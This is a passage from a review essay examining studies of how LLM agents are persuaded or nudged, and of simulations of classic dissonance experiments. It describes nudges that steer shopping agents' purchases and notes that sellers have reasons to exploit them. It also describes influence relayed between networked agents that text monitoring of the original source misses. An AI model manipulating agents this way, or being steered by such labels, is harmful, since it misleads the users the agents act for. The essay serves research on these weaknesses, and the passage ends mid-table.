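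Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest a practical risk. Someone might more easily get a model to accept an answer far from its own through a series of small, plausible steps, each with a few supporters, than by having a large crowd back the final answer. Wang and Koch's results on distance also suggest this. However, both teams measured only single steps, and a model that still has its original answer in the context window might stop changing its answer after the second or third step.

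## Experiments on whether influence changes what agents do

All of these experiments measure a statement, such as a rating of Putin or a position on a moral dilemma. A company that uses an agent cares more about what the agent does next, and a changed statement is weak evidence of that. People often don't act on their stated intentions, and models' descriptions of themselves mostly don't predict their behavior. The text that changed an agent's opinion on social media law may also have no bearing on its next job, and that job's instructions and the pages the agent reads while doing it soon make up most of its input.

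A conversation might also make an agent work faster or more carelessly without changing any opinion it states. A Wharton study published in *PNAS* in 2026 found that established principles of influence raised models' compliance on average. The study calls this human-like tendency "parahuman".

### What an agent's log records

The software that runs an agent can log its searches, the pages it opens, each version of a program it writes, what it buys and how long it takes. Researchers can collect this record without asking questions that might influence the agent, and they don't need a second model to score it. Purchases are the easiest to interpret, because the agent either bought the product or didn't.

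The other measures are more ambiguous. An agent that runs ten searches may be thorough, or it may keep failing to find what it needs. Repeated revisions to a program can reflect care or a bad first attempt. The time a task takes depends on how fast websites and servers respond as well as on the agent. A difference in the log therefore shows that something changed, but researchers have to check the finished work to find out whether the change matters.

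### Persuasion before an unrelated task

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it works on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. Their agents first chose between two opposing claims, for example about whether social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Another model then wrote one sentence of at most 28 words in favour of the side the agent had rejected. The agent had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words, and name something it would consider if the topic came up again.

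After more questions about its stance, the researchers gave the agent an unrelated task, either writing a difficult Python program or researching a topic on the web, such as how to help a friend quit smoking. To check that the tasks were unrelated to the claims, they measured the textual similarity between the two. It averaged 0.02, compared with 0.11 for tasks they knew were related.

One comparison group got no message. The other got a neutral message, such as a request for a cookie recipe in six bullet points, followed by the same number of turns and the same commitment questions. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

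Agents that got the persuasive message spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16.3 percent more websites than the baseline. The baseline here is the neutral message. Compared with agents that got no message, they took only about 15 percent longer, and they visited about 2 percent *fewer* websites, a difference well within chance. The averages per run were:

| | No message | Neutral message | Persuasive message, opinion kept | Persuasive message, opinion changed |
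|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.0 | 97.9 | 94.8 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pages opened | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The neutral figures come from an earlier version of the paper and differ slightly from those behind the headline percentages.

The neutral message alone cut research time by about a quarter, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between the neutral and persuasive runs. It asked for six bullet points, and the agent may have carried that instruction to be brief into its research, which makes the message a poor matched control. In a set of longer research tasks, the neutral message slowed agents down by 43 seconds and the persuasive message by only 24 to 27. Compared with the neutral message, persuasion therefore lengthened the work in the first experiment and shortened it in the longer tasks.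 An earlier conversation evidently affects later work, but these comparisons don't show that persuasion is the reason.

The last two columns of the table provide a more direct test of whether a changed opinion carried over into the research. They compare agents that changed their minds after reading a sentence with agents that read a similar sentence and did not. The two groups worked almost identically, so there is no sign here that the change of opinion mattered. However, the groups may have differed in other ways, since the agents' own responses determined which group they were in.

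Jeong and colleagues also tried persuading agents about moral dilemmas. Agents that kept their original judgement then took 105 seconds on the research task, compared with 84 for those that changed it and 87 for those that got no message. If a new opinion were driving the change in conduct, we would expect the opposite. However, the test used only one research topic and two dilemmas, and run times varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

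On the coding task, the persuasive message led to faster work and larger revisions. An analysis in an earlier version found no significant difference, in any of three models, between coding runs where the opinion had changed and runs where it had not.

The research agent also did its job badly in every condition. It was instructed to extract information from at least five websites but visited about two and a half on average. An agent that follows such instructions reliably might drift less, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a stronger model.

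### Opinions that changed without an argument

Jeong and colleagues expected more persuadable agents to show larger changes in their later work, but susceptibility did not reliably predict the size of these changes. Their measure of susceptibility may partly explain this. They asked for an agent's stance before and after showing it some content, then asked again after eight unrelated questions and answers. Susceptibility was the share of trials in which the opinion changed and stayed changed.

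They tried five persuasion tactics, such as citing authorities or evidence, and compared them with a row labelled "Baseline (none)". Many opinions changed in that row too:

| Percentage of trials | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, changed at first | 80 | 38 | 87 |
| Baseline, still changed at the end | 52 | 33 | 87 |
| Persuasion tactics, still changed at the end | 63–69 | 42–46 | 66–81 |

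The paper doesn't state explicitly what agents in the baseline row received. They may have answered the same question three times, or they may have received a neutral message followed by the commitment questions, which would have asked them to commit to the opposite position without any argument for it. The description of the test mentions "control content", which makes the neutral message somewhat more likely.

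Random answering can't explain the row, because a model answering at random would change its answer at most half the time. GPT-4.1 nano and Llama changed theirs far more often, so something in the procedure was making them switch sides. If the baseline included the commitment questions, those would be an obvious cause. The models may also have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

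Only the changes beyond the baseline can count as an effect of the argument. That leaves 12 to 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and 9 to 13 for Mistral Nemo. Llama changed its opinions less often when it read an argument than at baseline, so its high score shows that it switches sides easily in this procedure, not that it is easy to persuade. A better measure of susceptibility would subtract each agent's baseline rate before comparing agents.

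An earlier version of the paper also tested putting the opinion directly in the prompt instead of persuading the agent. Agents told that they believed a claim ran 27 percent fewer searches and opened 17 percent fewer pages than agents told that they had formed no belief about it. Telling agents that they disbelieved the claim made hardly any difference. The reduction among agents told they believed the claim is the study's clearest effect of a stated opinion on conduct, but it isn't persuasion, since the prompt also instructed the agent to let the belief influence how it weighed things. The "no belief" prompt also affected behavior. Agents given it averaged 4.3 searches, compared with 2.5 for agents with no added text, which is a larger difference than the belief made.

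### Nudges and shopping agents

A *nudge*, such as a "best seller" label, changes how a choice is presented to steer people towards one option without removing the others. Nudges suit experiments on agents because the outcome is the agent's choice, and researchers can add or remove a nudge while keeping everything else the same.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that alters a shopping website's pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in its cart. The researchers added one of ten lines below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". They tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same products.

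The nudges shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. A lower price shifted them by 9.4 points, a higher rating by 5, and the order of the products by 4. The largest of the corresponding effects on agents was more than 90 points, and Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as often three to ten times as susceptible as people.

This doesn't necessarily mean that agents give the labels more weight. Suppose that two products are equally attractive until one gets a label. A standard model of choice gives the probability of picking the labelled product as

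P = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/s))

where *u* is how much the label adds to the product's appeal and *s* is how much choices vary for other reasons, including differences in taste between people. If u/s is 0.4, the labelled product wins 59.9 percent of the time, a shift of 9.9 points, which happens to match the human result. Now take an agent for which the label adds exactly the same appeal but whose choices vary a tenth as much. Its u/s is 4, and it picks the labelled product 98 percent of the time, a shift of 48 points. The agent looks five times as susceptible only because it is more consistent.

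The experiment made such consistency likely, because each model is a single chooser with one set of tastes and most of the models ran at a temperature of only 0.1. Researchers could compare the weight that people and agents give a label by measuring how much cheaper the other product has to be to cancel the label's effect. If people give up the best seller to save $1 and an agent does so only to save $10, the agent actually gives more weight to the label.

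For a shop, however, the shift in choices matters most. A label that wins over one human customer in ten might win over nearly all the customers who use the same agent, so sellers would have a strong reason to find out which labels work.

Some of these responses may also not be biases. A two-for-one offer is a better deal, and a higher rating is some evidence of quality. In the main experiments, the agents knew nothing about what the user wanted, so they had little else to base a choice on. The effect of viewing order is harder to justify, because the order gives no information about either product.

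An earlier experiment shows more clearly when following a nudge is a mistake, because its task had a correct answer. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 of each prize. The prizes have different point values, which add up to 30. The contents are hidden, and in most versions the player gives up 2 points to reveal how many of one prize a basket holds. A basket picked at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

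In one version, the game offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. People ended up with this basket 51 percent of the time when it was not the default and 88 percent when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at 89 to 91 percent.

Taking the default was a good strategy for GPT-4o mini, even though the model was hypersensitive to the nudge by the usual measure. Without the default, it earned only 143 points, less than a random choice would have earned, because it spent so many points revealing information. With the default, it earned 180, slightly more than the 175 that people earned.

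Suggestions were less helpful. When the game recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest prize count, people took the recommendation 37 percent of the time and the models took it 62 to 99 percent of the time. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o matched people's earnings, at 171 points. With one, it earned at least 12 points less, while people's earnings hardly changed. This drop in earnings is better evidence of a harmful susceptibility than the size of the shift in choices alone.

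The models were less susceptible than people to some kinds of influence. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it less than half as often as people did. When one prize was made cheaper to reveal, people looked at it first 81 percent of the time, and most of the models did so less often. But people were better at ignoring the discount when the discounted prize was not worth checking.

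Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) predicts that reasoning will protect shopping agents from nudges that work automatically but make them more responsive to nudges that give them something to think about. A company that tested its agent with only one type of nudge could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether to turn reasoning on.

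### Persuasion in a network of agents

One agent can influence another through a third. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied this in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from real Twitter networks. One agent had instructions to promote a policy statement, and in half the runs a rival had instructions to oppose it. Over ten rounds, the other agents read a limited feed and could post, comment, repost, like, follow or do nothing. The study included 4,400 runs across 55 statements, five networks and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

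After each round, every agent except the persuaders answered a question about the statement with seven options. The researchers read the probability of each option, *p*ₖ, and calculated a score from 0 (certain opposition) to 1 (certain support):

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6

An agent that is equally likely to choose option 5 or option 6 scores (4/6 + 5/6) / 2 = 0.75. This score can reflect a shift too small to change the agent's most likely answer, and it avoids the noise from sampling a single answer. But the simulation also used each agent's current score to write its persona, so some of the persistence in the agents' opinions may come from the software repeating those opinions to them.

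With one persuader, 69 to 83 percent of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, compared with 22 to 52 percent in the densest network. Adding a rival reversed this pattern, with more agents moving towards the first persuader in the dense network than in the sparse ones. Since there was only one dense network, something other than its density could be responsible. The rival also shifted final opinions close to the answer the model gives with no persona or feed, and many agents swung back and forth on the way.

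To trace how influence spread, the researchers counted how many of a persuader's posts each agent saw directly and how many reached it through another agent. With two persuaders, a supporter and an opponent, each post seen directly was associated with a shift of 0.003 to 0.007 towards its author's side. An agent saw about 50 such posts from each side in a run, for a total shift of between 0.16 and 0.32. Relayed posts from the opponent were also associated with shifts towards the opponent's side in all four models. This association was usually much weaker than for direct posts, but it was about as strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results for the supporter's relayed posts were less consistent.

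Experiments on single agents can't show this relaying. An agent with no instructions to persuade anyone can pass on another's influence, so a company that monitors only the original source could miss part of its effect. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign which posts each agent saw. Their main regression also treats each agent in each round as an independent observation, which overstates how certain the results are.

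With only one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw had almost no relation to how far its opinion moved. This is odd, because so many agents moved towards the persuader. Perhaps a few posts were enough and the rest had no effect. Or perhaps the agents would have moved that way without a persuader, since their starting opinions came from their position in the network and not from the model. All 4,400 runs included at least one persuader, so they can't distinguish these explanations, but runs without one would help.

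The agents rarely said they had changed their minds: only 0.18 percent of their messages explicitly reversed a position, and 12.4 percent softened one. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* concludes that monitoring only the text will miss real shifts in opinion. But the agents answered the opinion question with the same feed of posts in the context window, so the score may partly reflect how the model answers a survey after reading those posts. If the score changed but the agents' messages and actions did not, it would be hard to say what a monitor had missed.

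The agents' actions give only limited evidence on this. GPT-4o agents commented more and reposted less when they saw the persuader's posts directly, while GPT-4.1 agents mostly pressed "like" regardless of how the posts reached them. None of the agents used outside tools or had a job beyond the network. Researchers could give agents such a job by having a group discuss two suppliers before one agent places an order, and adding an advocate for one supplier in a random half of the runs. Comparing the orders in runs with and without the advocate would show whether the advocate changed what the group did.

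## Simulated agents built from theories of attitude change

Most of the experiments so far take a finished model and look for human patterns in what it says or does. Researchers can also build an agent that reasons the way a theory says people reason, then check whether it behaves as people did. In April 2026 a team from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and Caltech did this for three theories of why people change their attitudes, in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*.

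Psychologists wrote these theories in ordinary language, which leaves out many details. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, for example, doesn't specify how a person notices that two thoughts conflict, or which one they will change. Anyone who implements the theory as a program has to decide both.

### From a verbal theory to a running agent

The simulations use Concordia, a software library modelled on tabletop role-playing games. Google's small open language model Gemma 2 plays both a character in a scene and the game master, who decides what happens after the character acts. Time moves in two-minute steps. At each step, the software combines the character's memories and latest observations into a text, and the model continues it by describing what the character does next.

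The theory comes in as a fixed series of questions that the model answers before the character acts. Each answer becomes part of the text for the next question. The team calls such a series a *decision logic* and wrote three of them:

- The *Festinger agent* summarises its situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs that bear on it, and looks for any logical conflict among them. If it finds an important one, it thinks of three ways to resolve it and picks one.
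- The *Aronson agent* follows Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, in which a conflict matters only if it threatens someone's view of themselves as moral and competent. It works like the Festinger agent but first states the standards by which the character judges itself, and looks for actions that violate them.
- The *Bem agent* follows Bem's self-perception theory and doesn't look for conflicts. It asks what kind of person the character is, judging by its actions, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it.

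Bem never specified a procedure, so the team borrowed these three questions from James March and Johan Olsen's work on how people follow social roles. If the Bem agent succeeds, March and Olsen's work may be part of the reason. For comparison, the team ran Gemma 2 on the same scenes with no decision logic.

### One agent in the boring-task experiment

The team's worked example is a character named Priya, who is offered $5 to tell a lie. As with every character, the software first draws a generation and a random Big Five profile, and Gemma writes memories to match. One memory explains how the character came to sign up for a study. The simulation starts an hour before the appointment, in a place that suits the character.

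At the laboratory, Priya signs consent forms and sits down at a board with 48 square pegs. The task is to turn each peg a quarter turn clockwise with one hand, over and over. The software adds a memory that Priya finds this tedious and somewhat boring. A stressed experimenter then asks Priya, as a favour, to tell the next participant, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. The software adds further memories that the payment is $5, that Priya considers this very little, and that Priya agrees to the request.

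The Festinger questions now produce a conflict, because Priya thinks the task was boring but has agreed to call it enjoyable. The software adds a sentence stating that the conflict makes Priya uncomfortable. Gemma generates three options for Priya: decide that $5 is a fair price, concentrate on helping the experimenter, or exaggerate how enjoyable the task was. A prompt includes a reminder that people tend to rationalise what they have done, and Gemma selects the first option. The thought that $5 is reasonable for a quick favour goes into Priya's memory.

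Priya then talks to Bob, who mentions that a friend found the task boring. At every step, the software asks the four survey questions from the original study, including how enjoyable the task was on a scale from −5 to +5. The character keeps no memory of these questions, so answering them can't affect what it does later.

Priya's solution is a strange choice of illustration because it changes the attitude to the money rather than the attitude to the pegs. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, considered this solution and thought it unlikely, since it is hard to convince yourself that a dollar is worth more than it is. If many agents did the same as Priya, the theory gives no reason for their enjoyment ratings to rise. The agents' stored thoughts would show how many did, but the study reports only the ratings.

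### The rebuilt experiments beside the originals

The team rebuilt two other classic experiments. In the item-rating experiment, from Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, people rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and rated the products again. The choice was hard if they had rated the two products about equally and easy if they had rated them far apart. In the worm experiment, from Comer and Laird's *Choosing to Suffer as a Consequence of Expecting to Suffer* (1975), people learned that they would have to eat a dead earthworm and waited ten minutes alone with it. The experimenter then said there had been a mistake and let them choose a harmless task instead.

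The team ran 50 simulations per condition:

| | People | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Plain model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Boring task (enjoyment, −5 to +5)** | | | | | |
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| **Item rating (change in rating)** | | | | | |
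| Hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| **Worm (percent who chose to eat it)** | | | | | |
| Assigned to eat it | 80 | 60 | 78 | 86 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 22 | 20 | 8 | 0 |

All three theory-driven agents show the main pattern in each experiment, but the plain model doesn't. The plain model went through the same scenes, so the added memories can't produce the effects by themselves, and the questions must contribute to them.

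Some of the details fit badly. On the boring task, where the simulation replaced the original $1 and $20 with $5 and $200, the Aronson agents moved 1.20 points above their control group after lying for the *large* payment. The small payment added only another 0.38, so most of their shift had nothing to do with being underpaid. The plain model also rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after agreeing to praise it for money than in the control condition. These differences are four to five times their standard errors, so the team's statement that the plain model shows no attitude change is wrong. Its rating changed, as GPT-4o's did after writing essays, but it didn't respond to the size of the payment in the way dissonance theory predicts.

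Festinger and Carlsmith expected a similar but weaker pattern in answers to a question about taking part in another such experiment. People scored 1.20 after the small payment and −0.25 after the large one, though with 20 people per condition the difference could have been chance. Among the simulations, the plain model came closest to this result, at 0.83 and 0.32. The Aronson and Bem agents scored slightly higher after the large payment than after the small one.

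The supplementary results appear to contain two errors. They swap two rows of the averages reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, which doesn't affect the main comparison. They also give agents negative averages on questions with a scale from 0 to 10. This suggests that the agents' answers were on some other scale, so it is safer to compare the direction of the effects than their size.

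The item-rating comparison has a bigger problem. The simulation study labels its figures as changes in the rating of the chosen item, but the human figures of 0.86 and 0.47 measure how far the ratings of the chosen and rejected items moved apart. Brehm's students rated the chosen item only 0.20 higher after a hard choice and 0.33 higher after an easy one. If the label is right, the plain model matches people exactly after a hard choice, and the theory-driven agents overshoot by a factor of six to eight. If the label is wrong and all the figures measure the change in the gap, the theory-driven agents do much better. Even then, the human data used here show no statistically significant difference between hard and easy choices. The difference was significant only among students who also read a report on the products.

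The experiment may not show attitude change even in people. Chen and Risen point out in *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and that choices partly reveal them. Suppose you like a radio slightly more than a toaster but carelessly rate both 6. You will probably choose the radio, and if you rate more carefully the second time, your ratings of the radio and toaster will move apart although your preferences haven't changed. To rule this out, researchers could have some agents rate everything twice *before* choosing.

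In the worm experiment, the 80 percent comes from 12 of 15 people, including some who said they didn't mind either way. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 55 to 93 percent, is too wide to show which of the three agents fits best. The control conditions are more informative. No human control chose the worm, but about a fifth of the Festinger and Aronson agents in the control condition did. Comer and Laird assigned their controls to a harmless task, whereas the simulated controls could choose from the start. Even with that difference, it is hard to explain by dissonance why an agent would choose to eat a worm when nobody had asked it to.

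### Tuning the agents and their surroundings

The first versions of the simulations mostly failed. In the item-rating experiment, agents expressed distrust of the manufacturers and the experimenter, raised concerns about surveillance, and sometimes criticised capitalism. The team then had the experimenter explain that "desirability" meant net usefulness, and gave each agent a memory of having no ethical concerns and finding the experimenter trustworthy.

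Agents treated the boring peg-turning task as meditation or an exercise in concentration. The team had the experimenter say that the task didn't test skill or focus, limited agents to simple actions with the pegboard, and added the memory that the task was tedious. All three changes were necessary. Agents also helped the stressed experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, so the team repeatedly added memories about how small or generous it was.

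Agents in the worm experiment brought up animal welfare and research ethics, and some looked forward to an adventurous meal. The problem arose partly because every character started the day in a library, which made them think like academics. The team let each character start somewhere more personal and presented the ten-minute wait as official procedure.

The team then added *self-affirmation*, in which people write about a value that matters to them before the experiment. This usually reduces attitude change in people, but at first it increased the agents' attitude change because it drew attention to values that the experiment seemed to violate. For the reported results, the team chose the values itself, such as "helpfulness" for the boring task and "rationality" for the worm. Unlike the Festinger and Bem agents, the Aronson agent did not need a value that suited the task, but its decision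 logic checks for a recent affirmation. If the affirmation outweighs the conflict, the next prompt describes the character as feeling no pressure to rationalise.

### Hidden conditions, or fitting the answer?

The team regards this tuning as part of the research. It argues that the classic experiments relied on assumptions of their time, for example that students would trust a man in a laboratory and see dull work as merely dull. The theories omit these assumptions, so people overlook them until a program fails without them.

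This has some merit. Gaps in a paragraph about dissonance are much harder to miss when writing a program from it than when reading it. The failures also suggest hypotheses, such as that people who find meaning in a dull task won't need to persuade themselves they enjoyed it.

But some of these conditions weren't hidden. Brehm's experimenter had already told students that desirability meant net usefulness, so the team was restoring an instruction from the original. And dissonance theory already explains why a good cause would weaken the effect. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the amount of dissonance as a function of

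D / (D + C)

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did and C is the total weight of those that support it. If D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.8. If helping someone in trouble raises C to 4, it falls to 0.5. The puzzle is that the people in 1959 also had a good reason to help, since the experimenter said the usual assistant was unavailable and the study needed someone. They still showed the effect. The agents needed the reason played down, which may tell us more about how helpful Gemma is than about a missing condition in the theory.

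The same doubt applies to the agents' ethical objections. The team attributes them to modern attitudes, but developers also train chat models to raise such concerns. Running the scenes on several other models would show whether the objections are specific to Gemma, and giving the pegboard task to students would test whether people today turn it into meditation.

The more serious objection is that the team tested and revised the theory-driven agents "until their decision logic successfully reproduced known empirical effects". A result that researchers adjust a model to produce can't then confirm the theory behind it. Bayes' rule shows why:

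odds after the result = odds before × P(fit | theory true) / P(fit | theory false)

If tuning would have continued until the agents fitted, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds stay where they were. Running the final version 50 times shows that the fit isn't a fluke of random sampling, but it doesn't correct for the tuning of earlier versions.

Parts of the prompts come close to stating the expected result. The Festinger agent's instructions rule out dissonance when a significant reward or force explains the action, and one of its memories describes $200 as very generous. A difference between $5 and $200 is therefore partly due to Gemma following instructions, but only partly, because no instruction tells the agent to rate the pegs more highly after accepting $5. The rule about force may also help explain the Festinger agent's 60 percent in the worm experiment, where being assigned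 to eat the worm could count as a force.

The results also do not favour one theory over another, since three agents with different reasoning all reproduced the main effects. To find out how easily a wrong theory could do the same, the team could write a decision logic in which people enjoy whatever pays best, and tune its surroundings with as much effort. If that agent also ended up preferring the $5 task, the success of the others would mean very little. A matched control would also help, such as an agent that answers the same number of questions, but about the furniture.

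The team also says that when an effect fails to appear, the surroundings may be at fault rather than the theory. That is true of any single failure, but if researchers can always blame the surroundings, no result can count against the theory. The original results may also be the wrong target. The 39-lab replication of a related dissonance experiment found almost no effect of free choice, so an agent tuned to match results from the 1950s could become less like people today.

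### A held-out experiment

To test the agents fairly, researchers would freeze the model, questions and standard memories, then run an experiment that nobody had used for tuning. They would publish the new scene and their predictions before running it. Otherwise they could rewrite the scene until it gave the result they wanted, and the experiment would no longer be held out.

In earlier studies similar to the worm study, people who did not first wait alone did not choose the unpleasant task. Researchers could therefore remove the ten-minute wait and see whether the agents stop choosing to eat the worm. An agent that still chooses it is probably continuing with its first assignment.

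The other candidate could distinguish between the agents. Comer and Laird told another 20 people that they would have to eat the worm, but then offered them a choice between the harmless task and giving themselves painful electric shocks. Ten chose the shocks. They included nine of the 13 who had mainly changed their view of themselves, for instance by deciding that they were brave or deserved to suffer, but only one of the seven who had decided that the worm wasn't so bad. This makes sense, because people who think they are brave can apply that belief to the shocks as well as the worm.

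The prompts imply different results here. The Festinger agent has to form a new thought about the particular things and people involved, and its instructions warn against broad generalisations, so it should mostly refuse the shocks. The Bem agent describes what kind of person it is, so it should accept them more often. If the agents did the reverse, that would count against the team's account of how they work, even though both fitted the results of the original worm experiment.

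A correct prediction would be evidence for these two programs more than for the theories. Comer and Laird thought dissonance theory could explain their results as well as self-perception theory could, so someone could write a Festinger agent that also concludes it is brave. The human comparison is also small, and the difference between nine of 13 and one of seven was only marginally significant. Gemma's training data may also have included descriptions of the study. The best held-out test would therefore be a new experiment on people, run after the agents had made their predictions. The tuning suggests presenting the peg task to half the participants as a mindfulness exercise and checking whether the effect of a small payment disappears. If it did, the team would have found a condition that applies to people as well as to Gemma.

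### Validating a simulation and trusting it to represent a mind

Researchers were arguing about how to validate simulated people long before language models. Critics of older *agent-based models*, such as Schelling's model of segregation, complained that the modellers had made up the agents' rules. Language models make agents' behaviour richer, but they also give modellers many more ways to fit a result. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that simulate groups of people with language models. They found that researchers often validated their simulations by judging whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by using outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they were studying.

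Larooij and Törnberg propose that validation should, at a minimum, address what the simulation is supposed to explain, use human data or preregistered experiments, and report several runs and, where feasible, checks on the main settings. The attitude-change simulations compare their results with human data and have plenty of runs, but they do worse on the other points. The team does not report systematically varying the wording or removing one question at a time, and says that both tests, which a robustness audit would supply, are still needed. The comparison with people also covers only final ratings and choices, while the theories are about what happens before those.

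Comer and Laird's data would allow a closer comparison, because the researchers measured how far people had changed their view of themselves or of the worm before choosing. Among the 15 people, the three who turned the worm down had the smallest, second smallest and fourth smallest changes. The software already stores the agents' thoughts, so researchers could check whether the agents that rethink the situation most are the ones that eat the worm.

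Another concern is that Gemma was very likely trained on text about Festinger. The plain model didn't show the main effects, which suggests that this training isn't enough by itself to produce them. But the Festinger questions use the word "dissonant" and describe how people rationalise, and this wording could prompt the textbook result, much as naming the Asch experiment made one model conform. Rewriting the questions without the theory's vocabulary would test this.

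Researchers disagree about whether an agent that passed all these tests would represent a human mind. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) traces this disagreement to two questions. The first is what makes something a model of something else. On one view, a model must share relevant properties with its target, as a scale model of a bridge does. On another, it's enough that scientists can use it to draw good conclusions. The second question is whether accurate results can justify trusting a model whose inner workings nobody understands, or whether we also need to know how the model produces those results.

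The DeepMind team claims only that its mechanisms are sufficient to produce the effects. A simulation can support that claim without resembling a brain. But sufficiency is weak evidence about people, since all three mechanisms were sufficient. To say that people change their attitudes *because* they go through something like these steps, the team would need evidence about the steps themselves.

Each decision logic leaves a written answer, which makes the agent's steps easier to examine than an ordinary chatbot's. We can read that Priya decided $5 was fair, but not why Gemma gave that answer or whether it influenced the rating that followed. Researchers could test whether it did by pausing the simulation and editing the stored thought. If changing it to "the pegs were quite relaxing" raised the enjoyment rating, while changing it to a thought about the weather had no effect, the written reasoning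 would be helping to determine the rating. If the rating stayed the same whatever they wrote, the agent would be reaching the right answer through a process that isn't in the theory.

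## The same study run on people and on models

The simulated pegboard experiment compared Gemma's characters with students from the 1950s. Any difference between them could come from the model, the theory, the altered scenes or the decades between the two studies. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by giving people and models the same materials and scoring both sets of answers the same way. They still have to decide what counts as getting the same result.

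### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose people and a model rate a new tax from 1 to 7, before and after reading an argument for it. Both average 4 across the two ratings. The people may have gone from 3 to 5 while the model answered 4 both times, so equal averages don't show that the argument had an equal effect.

People and a model can show the same average effect while responding to different arguments. Suppose a study tests two arguments about fairness and two about cost. People move two points after each fairness argument and not at all after the cost arguments, while the model does the reverse. Both move one point on average, but a campaign that used the model to choose an argument would pick one about cost, which wouldn't move people.

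Even a model that matches people on every argument may respond for different reasons. People might respond to the fairness arguments because they care about fairness, and the model because those arguments happened to be longer. The match would then disappear with a long argument about cost. LLaMA2-70B's good score on faux pas stories similarly disappeared when researchers changed the stories.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

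ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, makes it possible to compare how people and models respond to single arguments. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta (Δ). Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers told each of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, that it was the poster, then showed it one reply at a time and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

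GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most often, and it still got 41.1 percent of the replies wrong. Guessing would get half of them wrong. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Because half the replies earned a delta, chance agreement is 0.5 however often a model says yes. For GPT-5.5, pₒ is 1 − 0.411 = 0.589, so κ = 0.089 / 0.5 = 0.178. The other models scored lower, down to 0.079 for GPT-4o mini.

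MiniMax-M2.5 accepted 50.1 percent of the replies, almost exactly the posters' 50 percent, but it misjudged 43.5 percent of the replies. It was also the least stable model, giving the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5 percent of replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of replies and GLM-4.7 about a third, yet their error rates were similar to MiniMax's.

No model could have scored 1 without knowing more about the posters. Each label records how one person reacted, and someone else with the same opinion might have reacted differently. Some of the "failed" replies may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion, which the labels don't show. The prompt also asked for a substantial change of view, but posters sometimes awarded a delta for a partial concession. Chen and colleagues didn't have other people judge the same replies, so we don't know how much better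 a person would have done.

The models agreed with each other more than with the posters. The kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest was above GPT-5.5's agreement with people. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models share a way of judging arguments, but high agreement between models doesn't by itself show that they judge arguments by different standards from people. Two models that correctly predicted which replies would persuade a typical reader would always agree with each other, yet they would still often be wrong about a particular poster.

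### What persuaded people and what persuaded models

The features of the persuasive replies provide better evidence of different standards. Chen and colleagues estimated how each feature was related to a change of mind, holding the others constant. They report odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that the feature goes with more changes of mind and a number below 1 means that it goes with fewer:

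| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
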